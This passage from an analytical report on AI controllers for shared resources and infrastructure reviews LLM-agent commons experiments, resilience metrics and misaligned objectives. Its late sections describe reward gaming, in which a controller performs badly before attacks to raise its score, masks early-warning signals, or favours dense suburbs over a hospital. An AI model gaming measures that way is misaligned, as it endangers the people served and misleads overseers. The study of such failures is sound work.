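| Greater scarcity | 9.17 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 0.58 |

All three models kept the reserve healthy when it could regrow as fast as the households needed, but ran it down otherwise. Under greater scarcity, the agents effectively emptied it in 29 of the 30 runs. The average round in which this happened ranged from 14 to 20 across the models. An empty reserve does not regrow, so the agents then had to do without it, and they made at least 93% of their grid purchases in the second half of the run.

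The agents could have avoided this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated how a planner would act if it set one rule for all four households and valued each round's service at 95% of the previous round's. The planner never let the reserve fall below half its capacity, and this required only small cuts in electricity use. Under greater scarcity, each household would have to switch off about half a kilowatt-hour a night, which adds up to roughly 40 kWh for the group over 24 rounds by the experiment's equations. If the households instead draw their whole shortfall from the reserve until it is empty, roughly 110 kWh of the shortfall goes uncovered.

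### Why the agents emptied the reserve

Grok's gaps and early requests both match the calculated column almost exactly, with the early requests averaging 1.11 times the maximum regrowth. Its agents therefore seem to have asked for their whole shortfall every night until nothing was left, which amounts to a fixed quota above the maximum sustainable yield.

The match also means that the zeros in the table for the easier conditions are not evidence of restraint. Households that always took their whole shortfall would have done no harm under abundance. At equality, the reserve would have ended round 24 just above half full, though still falling. Under scarcity, the GPT and Gemini agents emptied the reserve more slowly than such households would have, so they did something to protect it, but not enough.

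The objective mentioned later rounds and the instructions warned of lost capacity, but the agents acted as if later rounds mattered little. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe them as "impatient optimisers" and support this by calculating what purely selfish households would do. If each household values the next round at 95% of the present one, the group keeps the reserve at or above half of its capacity. At 90%, the group empties it under greater scarcity. Service ten rounds ahead counts for 60% of its present value in the first case and 35% in the second. Selfish households can therefore preserve the reserve, but a modest drop in how much they value the future can lead them to empty it. The calculation is approximate and assumes that each household picks one rule and keeps to it.

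The researchers accept that poor planning, a poor grasp of regrowth or failed coordination could each have produced the same result. An even simpler possible explanation for Grok is that its agents never considered the future and just covered each night's needs. They had the information to make a better choice. They could see an expected inflow of about 9.17 kWh at the start and knew there were four households, so a sustainable share was about 2.3 kWh each, not 2.75.

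Two of the models are small versions built to be cheap, so lack of capability could plausibly explain the failures. But Grok-4.3, which is not one of these, did worst. The researchers also repeated the condition of greater scarcity with the models set to reason for longer. Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102, so much of its failure came from too little reasoning. GPT's gap rose from 0.394 to 0.463, which could be chance, and Grok's hardly changed. The experiment included none of the strongest models of 2026, which might not fail in the same way.

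### Fishing games in which the agents can talk

GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets agents coordinate. Five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, then see what everyone took and discuss it. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery ends. Otherwise the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. The group can take 50 tons a month (10 tons each) indefinitely.

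*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing game with 12 models, most of them from the original study. GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept the fishery going for all 12 months. The other nine, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and several Llama models, destroyed it within about two months. The split was very clear, but most results rest on three runs, and all of these models are now old.

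The difference between the models' results probably had little to do with communication. Several of the weaker models overfished the lake to collapse in the first month, before the agents could talk to each other. The GPT-4-turbo agents caught the maximum possible total in every run, so they must have been taking 10 tons each from the start.

Some of the weaker models lasted much longer when given one extra sentence, which told the agents that if everyone took more than a stated amount, there would be fewer fish next month. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini then lasted 12 months instead of one, and two Llama-3 models lasted 12 instead of two. Piatti and colleagues intended the sentence to make agents consider what would happen if everybody did the same. But it also states the sustainable catch, so it may have helped mainly because the agents no longer had to calculate that amount. Either way, the sentence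 changed the agents' information and not their objective, which suggests that their earlier failures were due to limited capability.

Curvo and colleagues also built a version with the same mathematical structure in which housemates have to remove rubbish before it makes their home unlivable. GPT-4o-mini and most of the other models that had ruined the lake passed this test, so poor arithmetic can't fully explain their earlier failures. Perhaps they tended to choose large amounts in both versions, which would empty the lake but keep the house clean.

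GovSim contains no shocks, so it tests whether agents can sustain a stock under steady conditions and provides little evidence about ecological resilience. Its efficiency score also penalises agents for catching less than the maximum. The GPT-4o agents scored 59% because they caught an average of 71 tons each out of a possible 120, leaving more fish in the lake. Catching less might have been the wiser policy if disease sometimes killed a third of the fish.

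Groups that mixed models provide the clearest evidence about coordination. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent sustained the fishery in every run. Three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents sustained it in only one run of three, and with two and three, it collapsed in the first month. The weaker agents cut their catches once the stronger ones had explained the problem, but if too many had overfished before the first discussion, the agreement came too late. A safety margin therefore also gives controllers time to coordinate. A majority of stronger agents was not always enough, as groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted less than four months on average.

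### People and language models under disruption

Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, did include shocks. They compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in a game where players try to pick as many apples as possible from six trees. How fast apples regrow depends on how many are left on the tree, and if someone picks the last one, the tree disappears for good.

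A program that picked apples without restraint played alongside every group. The researchers also removed apples one, two or three times in a game, with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of removing each apple, which made nine scenarios. Every group played the scenarios from mildest to harshest, and the AI agents could save lessons in memory for later scenarios.

The resilience score compared the course of each disrupted game with that of an undisrupted one. It combined the number of apples, the number of surviving trees, how equally the players shared the apples and how long they went between apples. Groups of people scored high throughout, whether or not they could talk. When the GPT-4 agents could not exchange messages, they scored much lower as the shocks grew. With messages, their scores held up in several of the moderate scenarios, but not when shocks were both frequent and large.

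People and AI agents ate about equally often. The researchers suggest that people left the last apple on a tree, while the GPT-4 agents tended to take it. Leaving the last apple would be a simple form of constant escapement, the fishery rule of never fishing a stock below a set size. The AI groups usually exhausted the apples before the game's 250 steps ended, so the researchers ran a harder, 1,000-step version with people only. About 60% of the trees were still standing at the end.

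Messages helped the AI agents, so part of their problem was coordination. But people did almost as well without messages as with them, which suggests that individual restraint can replace much of the communication. It is hard to conclude more from the resilience scores because Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues measured all four kinds of group against one shared baseline. A group that overpicks even in calm conditions therefore gets a low score whether or not it reacts badly to shocks. The comparison also used a 2023 model that received the game as a written summary, while the people saw it on a screen.

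Agents may also fail because they hold false beliefs about the resource, as the managers of northern cod did. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which agents compete for industry and military power while drawing on a shared biosphere. The researchers told the agents that using green energy would regenerate the biosphere, when it only slowed the loss. Agents depleted the biosphere less if they could see how much was left and had a record of whether their neighbours had kept their word. Better measurement can therefore help even when the controller misunderstands the system, although these agents also had better information about the other players.

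### Stronger models working alone

If a single agent controls a whole system and its score depends on how the system ends up, it can't fail because of poor coordination or an objective that ignores the future. This makes the experiment a fairly clean test of capability. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with hidden rules that players have to discover by trial and error. One of them, Ecosphere, is about an ecosystem.

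The player has a budget of 150 to stock a habitat with moss, algae, microbes, grazing animals and predators. The player then seals it, and a simulation runs for 30 days. Plants score nothing, grazing animals score 4 points each up to a limit, and minnows and newts score 20. Buying as many animals as possible fails, because the animals eat the plants faster than the plants grow back and the animals' waste turns into toxic gas. The best possible stocking scores 339 and includes one newt, which eats enough shrimp for the snails to survive.

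Each player had five attempts at the same habitat. The table gives scores as a percentage of 339. Claude Code and OpenCode are programs that let a model take actions and keep notes.

| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring person | 85.0 | 59.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 80.1 | 35.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 79.9 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash in OpenCode | 77.1 | 55.8 |
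| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 69.4 | 44.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 46.1 | 25.0 |

The best AI systems came close to the best human score, even though the comparison favored the human. Li and colleagues picked the top scorer from at least 21 students, while each AI figure for the best attempt is an average over three trials. The gap between GPT-5 Mini and the leading models shows that it is risky to judge AI controllers in general by small ones.

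Opus 5 in Claude Code reached 80% on its best attempts but averaged only 35% overall, so many of its habitats did badly. Its later attempts were no better than its earlier ones. Poor attempts matter little in a game, where the player keeps the best result, but a reservoir operator has to deal with the consequences of every attempt.

In Ecosphere, the player makes one decision and has no control afterwards. DreamGarden, another game in the set, requires a decision on each of 18 turns, and some actions help only after their effects have passed along a food chain. Opus 5 in Claude Code averaged 83% of an estimated best score in DreamGarden, compared with 79% for the top-scoring person. Leading models can evidently plan for delayed effects in a small ecosystem, at least when they are allowed to practise on it.

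AI systems don't always leave slack unprompted. In a third game, an innkeeper has to place guests in rooms without breaking hidden taboos. In one run, Opus 5 stated the relevant taboos correctly but filled the rooms greedily, which left no safe room for a later guest. It held rooms back on its next attempt.

None of these games has other agents competing for the same resource, and Ecosphere has no random shocks. A strong model could therefore do well in them and still empty a shared reserve. But it is much harder to use these games to argue that language models in general cannot understand an ecosystem.

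### Fishing rules learned by trial and reward

Language models follow objectives that people write in words, whereas a reinforcement learning program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually adopts the actions that earn more. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small neural network to set catches in simulated fisheries for up to 200 years. The reward was the weight of fish caught. If any species fell to roughly a tenth of its natural level or lower, the run ended with a penalty and the fleet lost all later catches, so the objective clearly took the future into account.

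They compared the network with the two standard rules, a constant share and constant escapement, both tuned to maximize reward. In a fishery with one species, the network learned a policy close to constant escapement. When three species interacted but the fleet caught only one, all the methods did about equally well. When the fleet caught two species that shared a predator, the network earned more than either rule and far more of its runs avoided near-extinction. It kept this advantage when the growth rate of one species slowly halved, a simple stand-in for climate change.

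The network did better than the standard rules because it used information about more of the system. The standard rules set the catch of each species based only on that species' numbers. The network also reduced fishing for both species when their predator became scarce, which gave the predator time to recover. A manager using a constant share could keep the predator safer by fishing less every year, but this considerably lowered the average reward. In this case, the learned rule was better for both catch and conservation. The study did not train a second network without the penalty for near-extinction, so it can't show how much of the reduction in fishing came from that penalty.

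The simulation assumed that the manager counted every fish correctly and that the fleet caught exactly what it was told to, which removes the error that did so much damage to northern cod. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues repeated the comparison with constant escapement under many biological settings, and the network kept its lead, but they trained a new network for each setting. This shows that the method works for a range of fisheries, but leaves open how a trained network would perform in a fishery that differs from its simulation.

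In the single-species fishery, the network sometimes fished hard when the stock was already very low. The researchers think it learned to do this early in training, when collapse was often close and catching the remaining fish brought the most reward. Once it had learned to avoid collapse, it rarely encountered such low stocks again, so it never unlearned the behavior. A controller can therefore perform very well in ordinary operation but do worst after a large shock, when ecological resilience matters most. Tests that start only from healthy conditions would miss this problem.

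A later study, *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (2024), examined a fish population with separate age groups. It reports that reinforcement learning can find harvest rules where exact methods had failed, including when managers see only part of the stock or the ecosystem changes over time. It does not settle how to handle fisheries made up of many connected local stocks.

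### Learning controllers in linked infrastructure

Ding and Pournaras (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures*, argue that networks of such controllers are well suited to running a city's traffic lights or a region's substations, provided that each controller learns from its own surroundings and a few neighbours. If one junction fails, the others can carry on, whereas a central controller is a single point of failure. However, a network of independent controllers can fail in a different way. The paper offers an argument and a research agenda, not an experiment.

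A traffic light that learns to shorten its own queue may send too many cars to the next junction, which spreads the jam. After an accident, holding cars back for a while might work better. Suppose this adds 10 vehicle-minutes of waiting at the first junction and prevents 25 at the next. A controller rewarded only for its own queue will never learn to do it. This apparent coordination failure comes from an objective that omits the neighbouring junctions, much as another objective might omit the future.

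The obvious fix is to reward every light for traffic along the whole road, but it is then hard to tell what each light's own action contributed. Ding and Pournaras treat this as one of the two main obstacles, along with unreliable communication. Suppose holding the cars saves the road 15 vehicle-minutes an hour overall, while ordinary variation in traffic changes the hourly total by about 200. It would take around 700 hours of records to reduce random error to half the size of the saving. Accidents and other disruptions are rare, so collecting that much data on them could take years. An engineer could simulate them instead, but the controller would then depend on whether the simulation had included the right disruptions.

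## Ways of measuring resilience

An engineer needs a numerical measure to reward a controller for resilience or to monitor how resilient a system is. Liu and colleagues report more than 70 definitions of resilience in the scientific literature, and measures based on different definitions can rank the same two systems differently.

### Resilience of what, to what and for whom

Every measure of resilience presupposes a state worth keeping and a set of disturbances that it should survive. Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001), in *From Metaphor to Measurement*, argued that researchers must specify both before they can assess resilience. One of their examples is the lakes in farming country around the North American Great Lakes, which can be clear or cloudy. Both states can be resilient, so a manager who wants clear water has to break down the resilience of a lake that is already cloudy. Carpenter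 and colleagues note that polluted water supplies and dictatorships can be highly resilient too. A controller rewarded for resilience in general could therefore score well by moving a system into a bad state that is hard to leave. For example, it could shut down a power grid, since no disturbance could then cause a blackout.

Measured resilience also depends on the period and area considered. Iron axes probably helped early farming societies to persist, because people could clear more forest and grow more food. Once they had cleared too much, leaving fields fallow no longer kept the soil fertile, so what made them more resilient in one period made them less resilient in the next. A region can likewise become more resilient by making other places less so. It may get through a drought on supplies from the rest of the country, which works until many regions need help at once. A water controller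 scored on one town might look very resilient only because it drains the next town's reservoir every dry summer.

Measuring resilience also requires deciding whose losses count. In the lake districts, farmers benefit from fertiliser and manure that wash phosphorus into the water, which harms the people who drink the water or fish in it. A similar choice arises when scoring groups of AI agents. *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues, 2024) combines the agents' individual results into one curve using an explicit rule, which can include a measure of inequality. Without such a measure, a power company that serves 90% of its customers during a week-long shortage gets the same score whether it rotates short outages among everyone or leaves one district without power all week.

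### Service lost during a disruption

The most direct measure adds up the service that customers miss. Let *Q*(*t*) be the service at time *t* as a share of its normal level. If a disruption starts at *t*₀ and full service returns at *t*₁, the loss is

*L* = ∫ (1 − *Q*(*t*)) d*t*, from *t*₀ to *t*₁.

Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed this kind of measure in 2003 for communities hit by earthquakes. It requires only a record of service and a definition of the normal level.

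Suppose a town's water service falls to 40% and recovers steadily over 10 hours. The loss is 0.6 × 10/2, or 3 hours of full service. If service instead falls to 80%, stays there for 15 hours and then recovers at once, the loss is 0.2 × 15, which is also 3 hours. The town could probably cope with the shallow disruption by asking people not to water their gardens, but the deep one might leave too little pressure for fire hoses. The two disruptions get the same score because a shorter duration offsets a greater depth in the formula.

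Resilience can be reported as two numbers instead of one. *Using historical utility outage data to compute overall transmission grid resilience* (2019) separates the size of a blackout from the time needed to restore power, because the two probably require different strategies. For wireless networks, Bennis (2025), in *Resilient-Native & Intelligent NextG Systems*, suggests one number for whether the network recovers from a failure within a set time and another for whether it can keep working for a set time.

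The choice of normal level can also distort the score. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues compare a group's performance with its performance in an undisturbed run, so a group that always performs badly can score close to 1. Their formula also counts the time before the disruption as perfect performance. Suppose a group works at 70% of its normal level from the disruption until the measurement ends 10 hours later. If the measurement began 10 hours before the disruption, the score is (10 + 7)/20, or 0.85. If it began 90 hours before, the score is 0.97.

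In power grids, a few enormous blackouts can outweigh all the others, which makes averages unreliable. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2025) studies the records of five US utilities over periods of 6 to 17 years. It estimates the cost of each event from the customer hours lost and examines the costliest 5% or 10% of events. Among these, the share costing more than *c* was roughly (*c*/*c*₀)^(−*α*), where *c*₀ is the cost at which an event counts as large and *α* ranged from 0.73 to 1.47.

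When *α* is 0.75, events ten times as costly are only 5.6 times as rare. Each tenfold step in cost therefore adds more to the expected loss than the step before, and the average never converges, however long the record. Real costs have an upper limit, so Ahmad and Dobson repeated the calculation with a cap equal to a month without power for every customer. For four of the five utilities, engineers would still need at least 100 times as many events to estimate the average cost of a large blackout as precisely as they can estimate Ahmad and Dobson's own measure. One of these utilities, which has 11 years of records, would need more than a thousand years of them. Ahmad and Dobson conclude that engineers can't apply conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, to such data.

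They propose reporting the probability of a large event together with the average base-10 logarithm of its cost. For the utility with 11 years of records, this average is 0.96, which corresponds to about $9 per customer served, with a standard error of about 3%. The worst event cost $3,523 per customer. The average is stable because taking logarithms gives such events little weight. If the worst event had cost ten times as much, the average would have risen by less than 0.003, and halving the cost of four $10 events would have more than cancelled the rise. The measure summarises a utility's history well, but a controller that optimised only this measure could accept a much worse catastrophe in exchange for slightly less costly storms.

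Records of lost service also don't show a shrinking safety margin. Under a quota of 100 kilotonnes, the example fish stock declines for 45 years, but a loss score based on the catch would stay perfect throughout.

### Return rate and early warnings

A system near a threshold often recovers more slowly from small disturbances, and operators may be able to detect this before customers lose any service. Researchers call it *critical slowing down*. Let *x* be the deviation of a system from its normal state, *λ* the rate at which it returns, and *σ* the strength of the random disturbances that keep pushing it away:

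d*x* = −*λx* d*t* + *σ* d*W*,

where d*W* is the random push during a short time d*t*. Three quantities then depend on *λ*:

- The return time is 1/*λ*.
- The autocorrelation, which measures how closely a reading resembles the one taken a time *h* earlier, is e^(−*λh*).
- The variance of the readings is *σ*²/(2*λ*).

If the recovery rate *λ* falls from 0.5 to 0.1 per hour, the return time rises from 2 to 10 hours and the variance increases fivefold. The hourly autocorrelation rises from 0.61 to 0.90. An operator can calculate the autocorrelation and variance from routine readings without a model of the system.

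But the variance can rise for other reasons. If the disturbances become 2.24 times as strong, the variance also increases fivefold, though the system recovers as fast as before. The autocorrelation stays at 0.61 in that case, so it helps to check both. In *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) point out that replacing a sensor can bias both measures, and recommend supplementing the variance with direct estimates of the return rate, for example by giving the system a small push and timing its recovery.

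Even an accurate return rate measures only engineering resilience. It indicates ecological resilience only if the same pressure reduces both, as a rising fixed quota does in the Schaefer model. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe three ways a system can cross a threshold without its recovery slowing first. Random disturbances may carry it across, conditions may change faster than it can adjust, or a single large shock may be enough. In some models, recovery speeds up and variance falls as the safe region narrows, so an operator watching for slower recovery would mistake this for a gain in resilience.

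These signals also require a lot of data. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes cite a guideline of at least 30 to 50 readings for each estimate, and an operator needs a series of estimates to see a trend. If scientists survey a fish stock once a year, even one estimate takes at least three decades. A grid sensor that records ten readings a second collects 50 in five seconds, but readings so close together largely repeat one another.

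Early warnings therefore look promising for power grids, but most of the tests have used models. *Understanding early indicators of critical transitions in power systems from autocorrelation functions* (Ghanavati, Hines and colleagues, 2013) analysed three small power system models. Autocorrelation and variance often increased before a transition, and voltage variance was consistently a good warning of voltage collapse. However, *Critical slowing-down as indicator of approach to the loss of stability* (2013), which used simulations of two standard test grids, reports that some supposed signs of slowing down can appear when the grid is not slowing down.

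*At the edge of Donsker's Theorem* (2025) applied a statistical method for finding unusual stretches of data to an hour of grid frequency readings from Freiburg, Germany, on the day of the Iberian blackout. The method identified the blackout and several anomalies directly before it, which the paper suggests might serve as an early warning. But one hour around one blackout can't show how many false alarms the method would raise on ordinary days.

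Frequency may also be the wrong quantity to monitor for failures that begin with rising voltage. According to *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026), the voltage problems stayed largely within Spain and Portugal, while the frequency disturbances spread across continental Europe. A sensor in Germany was therefore badly placed to detect the rise in voltage that started the cascade. *A Time-to-Boundary Margin for Transient Stability* (2026) proposes measuring how much time a grid has before its generators fall out of step, and uses slower recovery from disturbances as a warning that needs no accurate model. This approach has a similar limitation, because the Iberian grid crossed a voltage limit instead. That would require a separate measure, which the paper only sketches.

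Early warning signals have performed poorly on lake data. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested them on plankton records from nine lakes. Their data included 44 series that led up to the kind of abrupt transition the theory describes and 242 that did not. They prepared the data in the way that most favoured the signals, yet most signals did no better than chance. The best method combined several plankton series. Its estimated probability of being right was 0.59 with monthly data and 0.71 with yearly data, and the uncertainty range included 0.5 in both cases.

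One version of a machine-learning model detected 92% of coming transitions in monthly data, but it correctly classified only 20% of the series without a transition. At those rates, 44 series with a transition and 242 without would produce about 40 correct alarms and 194 false ones. In an earlier test in five freshwater ecosystems, Gsell and colleagues (2016) found some signals several years ahead of a transition, but their reliability varied and different signals seldom gave the same result.

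This failure is partly due to the lakes themselves. Of the 18 plankton communities that O'Brien and colleagues classified, two in each lake, only four appeared to have changed in the way the theory requires. A signal that relies on slowing down can hardly predict a transition without it, and lake managers rarely know in advance which kind of change to expect. Grid engineers, by contrast, can use the equations for voltage collapse to work out what kind of transition to expect and which quantity to monitor.

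### The size of the safe region

When researchers know a system's equations, they can measure its distance from the threshold directly. For a clear lake, Carpenter and colleagues use the gap between the present amount of phosphorus in the water and the amount above which the lake would turn cloudy. This gap depends on the amount of phosphorus stored in the mud, which changes slowly. The lake's resilience is infinite if the mud holds so little phosphorus that the lake returns to its clear state from any starting point, and zero if it holds so much that the lake always turns cloudy. Between these extremes, the gap measures resilience, as the gap between stock and threshold does in a fishery.

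In a power grid, thousands of quantities can deviate at once, so a single distance describes it less well. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, argued that the traditional analysis of small disturbances is too local to show how stable a state is. They proposed *basin stability*, which is related to the size of the whole region from which a system returns. If *B* is that region and *ρ*(*x*) is the probability density that a shock leaves the system in condition *x*, then basin stability is

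*β* = ∫ *ρ*(*x*) d*x*, taken over *B*.

Engineers simulate *L* random shocks and count the number, *s*, from which the system recovers. They estimate *β* as *s*/*L*, with a standard error of √(*β*(1 − *β*)/*L*). With 180 recoveries from 200 shocks, the estimate is 0.90 and the standard error is about 0.02. Halving the error takes four times as many simulations.

If a simulated system recovers from all 200 shocks, the standard error formula gives an error of zero, but the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Engineers would need about 30,000 recoveries without a failure to show, at the same confidence, that the rate is below one in 10,000. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* (2016), which simulated 200 shocks at each of 5,000 nodes, used a statistical correction for cases where all or none of the runs recover.

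The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research reported that Menck and colleagues, using basin stability, found a far larger safe region in more regular networks, which would explain why real power grids are so regular.

The result depends heavily on the shocks that engineers choose. *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions* (2018) makes this explicit by writing the distribution of shocks into the definition. Take a system A that recovers from any shock smaller than 10 and a system B that recovers from any smaller than 5. If shocks of every size in the assumed range are equally likely, their scores are as follows:

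| Assumed range of shocks | Basin stability of A | Basin stability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 0 to 10 | 100% | 50% |
| 0 to 20 | 50% | 25% |

An engineer who tested only the mildest shocks would conclude that A and B are equally resilient.

An average over all shocks can also hide a weak spot. A grid might recover from 99% of them and still collapse after a small disturbance at one substation. *Ambient Forcing* (2022) describes a version of this measure that disturbs one node at a time and scores each separately. Reporting the smallest shock that caused a failure would also help, since it is closer to the safety margin than the average is.

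Basin stability counts every eventual return as a success, even if the system passes through dangerous conditions on the way. Suppose a simulated voltage rises to 450 kilovolts before settling at a normal level. Many power stations on the real Spanish grid would have disconnected before the voltage settled. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* therefore also measures *survivability*, the share of simulations in which the system never leaves an acceptable range.

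*Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016) reports that in some systems, safe and unsafe starting conditions are so finely mixed that a computer's rounding errors can matter as much as the sampling error. For most infrastructure, an inaccurate model is probably a bigger problem than rounding errors. A simulation that assumed every Spanish power station followed the rules for disconnecting would have overstated the grid's resilience, however many shocks it included.

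### The balance of flows in a network

Robert Ulanowicz and colleagues proposed an index in 2009 that requires neither a disturbance nor a threshold, only a map of what flows where. Let *p*ᵢⱼ be the share of the total flow that goes from *i* to *j*, *p*ᵢ the share that leaves *i*, and *q*ⱼ the share that arrives at *j*. The index uses two sums over all the routes:

*C* = −Σ *p*ᵢⱼ ln *p*ᵢⱼ and *A* = Σ *p*ᵢⱼ ln(*p*ᵢⱼ/(*p*ᵢ*q*ⱼ)).

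*C* is larger when the flow is spread more evenly over more routes. *A* is larger when you can better predict where a flow ends from where it starts. The ratio *a* = *A*/*C* is 1 if every source supplies a single destination and every destination has a single source, an extreme that Ulanowicz and colleagues associate with efficiency. It is 0 if every source divides its flow among the destinations in the same proportions. The simplest form of the index, −*a* ln *a*, is zero at both extremes and highest when *a* is about 0.37.

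Suppose two equal reservoirs supply two equal towns. If each reservoir serves only its own town, *a* is 1, and if each divides its water equally, *a* is 0. If each sends 90% to its own town and 10% to the other, *a* is 0.36, almost exactly the supposed optimum. But if one reservoir fails, the towns' supply depends on the other's spare water and the capacity of the connecting pipes, neither of which is in the formula. Two towns with separate supplies and a large emergency pipe, normally empty, would get the worst possible score, yet they might cope better with a failure than towns with the 90/10 split.

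Support for the optimum is weak. The peak at 0.37 follows from the choice of −*a* ln *a*, and a different function would peak elsewhere. Ulanowicz and colleagues also included an exponent that moves the peak, and they chose its value to suit food webs that ecologists had already mapped, so the match between those webs and the optimum is not an independent test. Even if lasting food webs do cluster around one value, that would not show that moving a power grid to that value makes it more resistant to collapse. The index may still help planners notice a network that relies on very few routes.

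### When a measure becomes a reward

A measure can work well for an observer and fail as an objective, because a controller may find ways to raise the score without making the system safer. Garcés, Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, used a score that shows how easily this could happen. They compared learning controllers under cyberattacks, and one of their resilience scores is

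1 − (error after recovery)/(error before the attack),

with negative results counted as 0. The error is the average squared distance from the target. A controller with an error of 1 both before and after the attack has recovered completely, but it scores 0. Another with an error of 10 before and 2 after scores 0.8, although it is less accurate at both times. Garcés and colleagues used this score alongside several others to compare controllers, not to train them. If an engineer did train a controller on it, the controller could earn more by performing badly until an attack came.

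Early-warning signals are also easy to suppress. Suppose a system's own return rate has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1 an hour, and a controller adds a correction that contributes another 0.4. The autocorrelation drops back to 0.61 and the variance to its old level, so the system looks healthy again. It does recover faster from small disturbances. In a large one, however, the valve or generator that supplies the correction may reach its limit, and then only the system's own weak recovery counters any further deviation. A controller rewarded for low variance would learn to make such corrections whether or not they moved the system further from its threshold.

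Other measures have similar loopholes. If a controller's reward depends on how many customers have power again after an hour, it can reconnect dense suburbs first and leave a remote hospital until last. If its reward is basin stability, it can prepare for the simulated shocks and neglect the rest, or exploit errors in the simulation. A human manager whose bonus depended on the same measure would have the same incentive. The formulas imply that these loopholes exist, but not how often a controller would find them in practice.

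### Which measures to combine for an AI controller

For infrastructure with a known threshold, the first measure should be the safety margin, expressed in physical units and counting only the slack operators could use in time. On the Spanish grid, this would have meant measuring the gap in kilovolts between the grid's voltage and the lowest voltage at which power stations actually disconnected. Engineers would also have needed to know how much more reactive power the grid could absorb within a minute. The margin shrinks before customers lose service, and engineers can check it against the equipment.

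Engineers should simulate shocks as well as measure the margin, because several moderate failures together can cause a collapse that no single margin predicts. They should report the results for each part of the network, including the smallest shock that caused a failure and the number of runs that left the acceptable range before recovering. Someone other than the controller's developers should choose at least some of the shocks and keep them out of its training, so that the controller isn't trained to handle only the shocks in the test.

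Both of these measures depend on a model, which may be wrong. Operators can check the model by deliberately making small disturbances to the real system. If the system recovers more slowly than the model predicts, the calculated margin is suspect too. Where it is safe, operators should repeat the test with the controller's corrections reduced, to see how much of the recovery depends on them. Given the false alarms in the lake data, autocorrelation and variance are better used to prompt an investigation than to trigger automatic action, and the controller's reward should not include them.

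The record of actual disruptions should be the final check, with depth, duration and the frequency of large events reported separately. It changes too slowly to guide daily decisions, but it is the only one of these measures that shows what customers experienced. A report can add the average logarithm of the cost for comparisons over time, as long as it also lists the worst events individually.

Combining these measures into one index would undo much of the benefit of keeping them separate, because a controller could make up for a smaller margin with a better score on something else. The Ulanowicz index adds little here, since engineers who can map a system's flows can usually also find its capacities.

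Managers of fisheries and lakes have a harder task. They seldom know where the threshold is, their simulations are less reliable, and a deliberate disturbance could do lasting harm. They have to rely more on monitoring slow variables, such as phosphorus in lake mud, and on staying far enough from the estimated threshold to allow for a large error in the estimate.

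## Ways of writing resilience into an AI controller's objective

Engineers who can measure a grid's safety margin still have to decide how to make an AI controller maintain it. If they leave the margin out of the objective, even a capable AI can fail to maintain it, and a better optimiser may only make the failure more complete. Both points can be explained mathematically.

### What happens to a quantity the objective omits

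Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled an AI that optimises only some of the things people value. They make four main assumptions:

- People value several attributes of the world, and more of each is better.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so once everything is in use, raising one means lowering another.
- The AI's score rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.
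- The AI keeps improving its score for as long as it can.

If the AI settles anywhere, every attribute left out of its objective is at its minimum. Otherwise, the AI could lower one of those attributes slightly, put the freed resources into an attribute that the objective includes, and score higher.

This may be harmless if the minimum is tolerable. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the outcome can fall below any chosen level of welfare if the ignored attribute can fall far enough and if moving the world far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Among the states that are at least as good as the chosen level, one gives the AI its highest score. The AI can still beat that score by taking more from the ignored attribute, so its optimum falls below that level.

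One example is a social media feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Welfare is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, so welfare starts at 16. An AI that pursues only revenue and engagement raises welfare at first, to a peak of 20 when all four attributes reach 5, so a short trial would show only the improvement. If the AI continues until diversity and well-being are at zero, revenue and engagement reach 7.1 each and welfare drops to 14.1.

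The same thing can happen to a grid's *reserve*, the generating capacity kept ready in case a power station fails. Suppose reserve costs $10 per megawatt (MW) per hour and the AI can hold either 100 or 300 MW. If its objective is only to minimise the hourly bill, it will hold 100 MW.

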